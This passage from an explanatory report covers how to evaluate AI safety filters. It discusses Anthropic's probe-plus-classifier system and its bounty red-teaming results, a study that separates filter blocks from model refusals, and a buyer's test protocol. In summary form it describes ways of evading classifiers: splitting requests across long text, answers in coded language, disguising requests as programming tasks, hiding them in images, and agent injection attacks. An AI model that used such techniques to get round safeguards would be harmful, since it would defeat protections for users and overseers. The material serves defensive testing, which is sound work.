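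2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses the exchange if the total is too high.

The combined score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Higher values mean the exchange is more likely to be harmful. If the probe scores it 2 and the classifier scores it −1, the result is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, so a high probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score.

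To test the system, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares the final system with three earlier ones. Costs are relative to the first system, not to the cost of running Claude.

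| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live requests refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and discovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack method got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

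The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, which the system scored without acting on the scores. At 0.05%, the system would refuse about 500 requests in a million, some of which may be real attacks. In 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.38% for its original classifiers and a 23% increase in computation. If the first system in the table adds about as much computation as those classifiers did, the final one adds less than 1%.

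The low refusal rate and cost are better established than the improvement in security. At the first system's rate of discovery, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the second system's rate, they would have found one or none almost half the time. The last row is therefore weak evidence that the final system is harder to break than its predecessors, though it shows that breaking it takes a lot of work.

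Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, so this too is a vendor testing its own product. But the paper reports that expert testers outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found jailbreaks that worked against the third system across the target questions. Nobody in the programme had managed this. A similar team might do the same to the final version.

Very little of this success carries over to a purchased filter that reads only the input. In Anthropic's first system, the input classifier missed requests that attackers had split up and scattered through a long, harmless-looking text. The output classifier missed answers in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. Reading the question and answer together makes both tricks harder. The probe also needs the model's internal activations, which an outside vendor usually can't access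 for a closed model such as Claude.

The task is also narrower, because detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, whereas an order to forward a file may be harmless or an attack depending on who wrote it. The two results do not contradict each other, because attackers in Anthropic's test needed one method that worked on most of eight difficult questions, while the attacker in Nasr and colleagues' test only needed the agent to take one wrong action.

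Evading the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion methods on a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but only 49% with one method and 32% with the other. This loss matters far more to an attacker who wants a complicated recipe than to one who wants an agent to send an e-mail.

### Whether the filter or the model refused

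A guarded model often refuses harmful requests by itself, so a test of the whole system can give the filter credit for the model's work. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. When a filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the prompt. Anyone running the test can therefore count the fixed messages, then count the model's own refusals among the rest:

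filter's share = filter blocks / (filter blocks + model refusals)

In one test, the text filter WildGuard screened 100 harmful requests disguised as programming tasks before they reached a small open model, InternVL3-8B. The filter blocked 28 and the model refused another 34, so the filter accounted for 45% of the 62 requests stopped.

Even 45% overstates what the filter prevented. It blocked 28 requests but stopped only about nine successful attacks, since 57 of the 100 attacks succeeded without it and 48 with it. Most of the 28 would presumably have failed anyway, because the model would have refused or given a useless answer. (The 62 refusals and 48 successes add up to more than 100 because separate AI judges counted them and sometimes disagreed.) The filter was tested on two models with two disguises each, and this was the smallest of the four reductions. The largest was 20 percentage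 points, and three of the four were statistically significant.

The filter's share depended heavily on what text it received.

| What the filter received | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disguised request, as sent | 28 | 34 | 45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |

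The case in the second row cannot happen in real use, because an attacker does not supply the undisguised request, but it can easily happen in a test. Software for running such experiments may store both the original request and the disguised version, and a researcher who passes the original to the filter by mistake will report a misleadingly high detection rate. Haoyu Zhang and colleagues checked the released code of several projects and found this hazard in some of them, but they found no published result that it had inflated.

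The third row shows a real weakness, because WildGuard reads only text. In one test of this kind, a text-only filter blocked none of 100 requests, and the model behind it, InternVL3-8B, refused 91 of them. A results table would have shown a 91% refusal rate for the filter.

The same arrangement failed with Pixtral-12B, which is more willing to answer. Without a filter, 60% of requests in images succeeded. The rate was 59% with one text-only filter and 61% with another, but a filter that could read images cut it to 2%.

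### A test a buyer could run

The first step is to get written permission to test the product and publish the results. *IBIB* points out that a private order may override a provider's public terms, so a large customer can try to negotiate this permission.

The buyer then needs harmless requests from its own application. Suppose it collects 20,000, including the unusual ones that its engineers and lawyers send. It can use half to set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the other half to check that the threshold gives that rate. Every product should run at the same false-positive rate. A product that returns only a yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the buyer has to report its false-positive rate beside its detection rate.

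Privacy rules may forbid staff from reading real traffic. Faulkner and colleagues tried having a second model judge whether the guardrail's decisions were correct. The weakest of their three guardrails was right 58% of the time, so a judge that approved every decision would have been 58% accurate. GPT-5.4, given ten worked examples, was 84% accurate. However, the second model has to read the requests themselves. When it received only scrambled fingerprints of them, its accuracy was 59%. A company with strict rules would do better to collect requests from employees or customers who agree to take part.

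The attacks should be new, written for this application after the vendor has frozen the version being tested. Attacks on a travel assistant might try to change a booking or extract a passport number. With 300 attacks, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a good product from a poor one, but not to rank two good ones.

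The buyer should run each attack twice, once with the filter and once without. Suppose the filter blocks 210 of 300 attacks, a detection rate of 70%. If 90 attacks succeed without the filter and 60 succeed with it, the filter has prevented 30 successful attacks, a third of the 90. The model would have stopped the other 180 blocked attacks without the filter. The buyer should also count how many ordinary tasks the application completes with and without the filter. Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so it helps to repeat the runs.

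Finally, the buyer should hire people to attack the system and let them adapt their attacks as they go. One group could see only what an outsider would see, while another also receives the filter's verdicts and scores. Both should attack the application as customers will use it, since Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifier works. Each group should spend equal time with the filter on and off, with different tasks for each so that nobody can reuse an earlier success, and record the hours and attempts before each success. If the filter raises the typical time to a first success from one hour to three, the buyer can weigh the extra two hours against the product's price and the legitimate requests it blocks.
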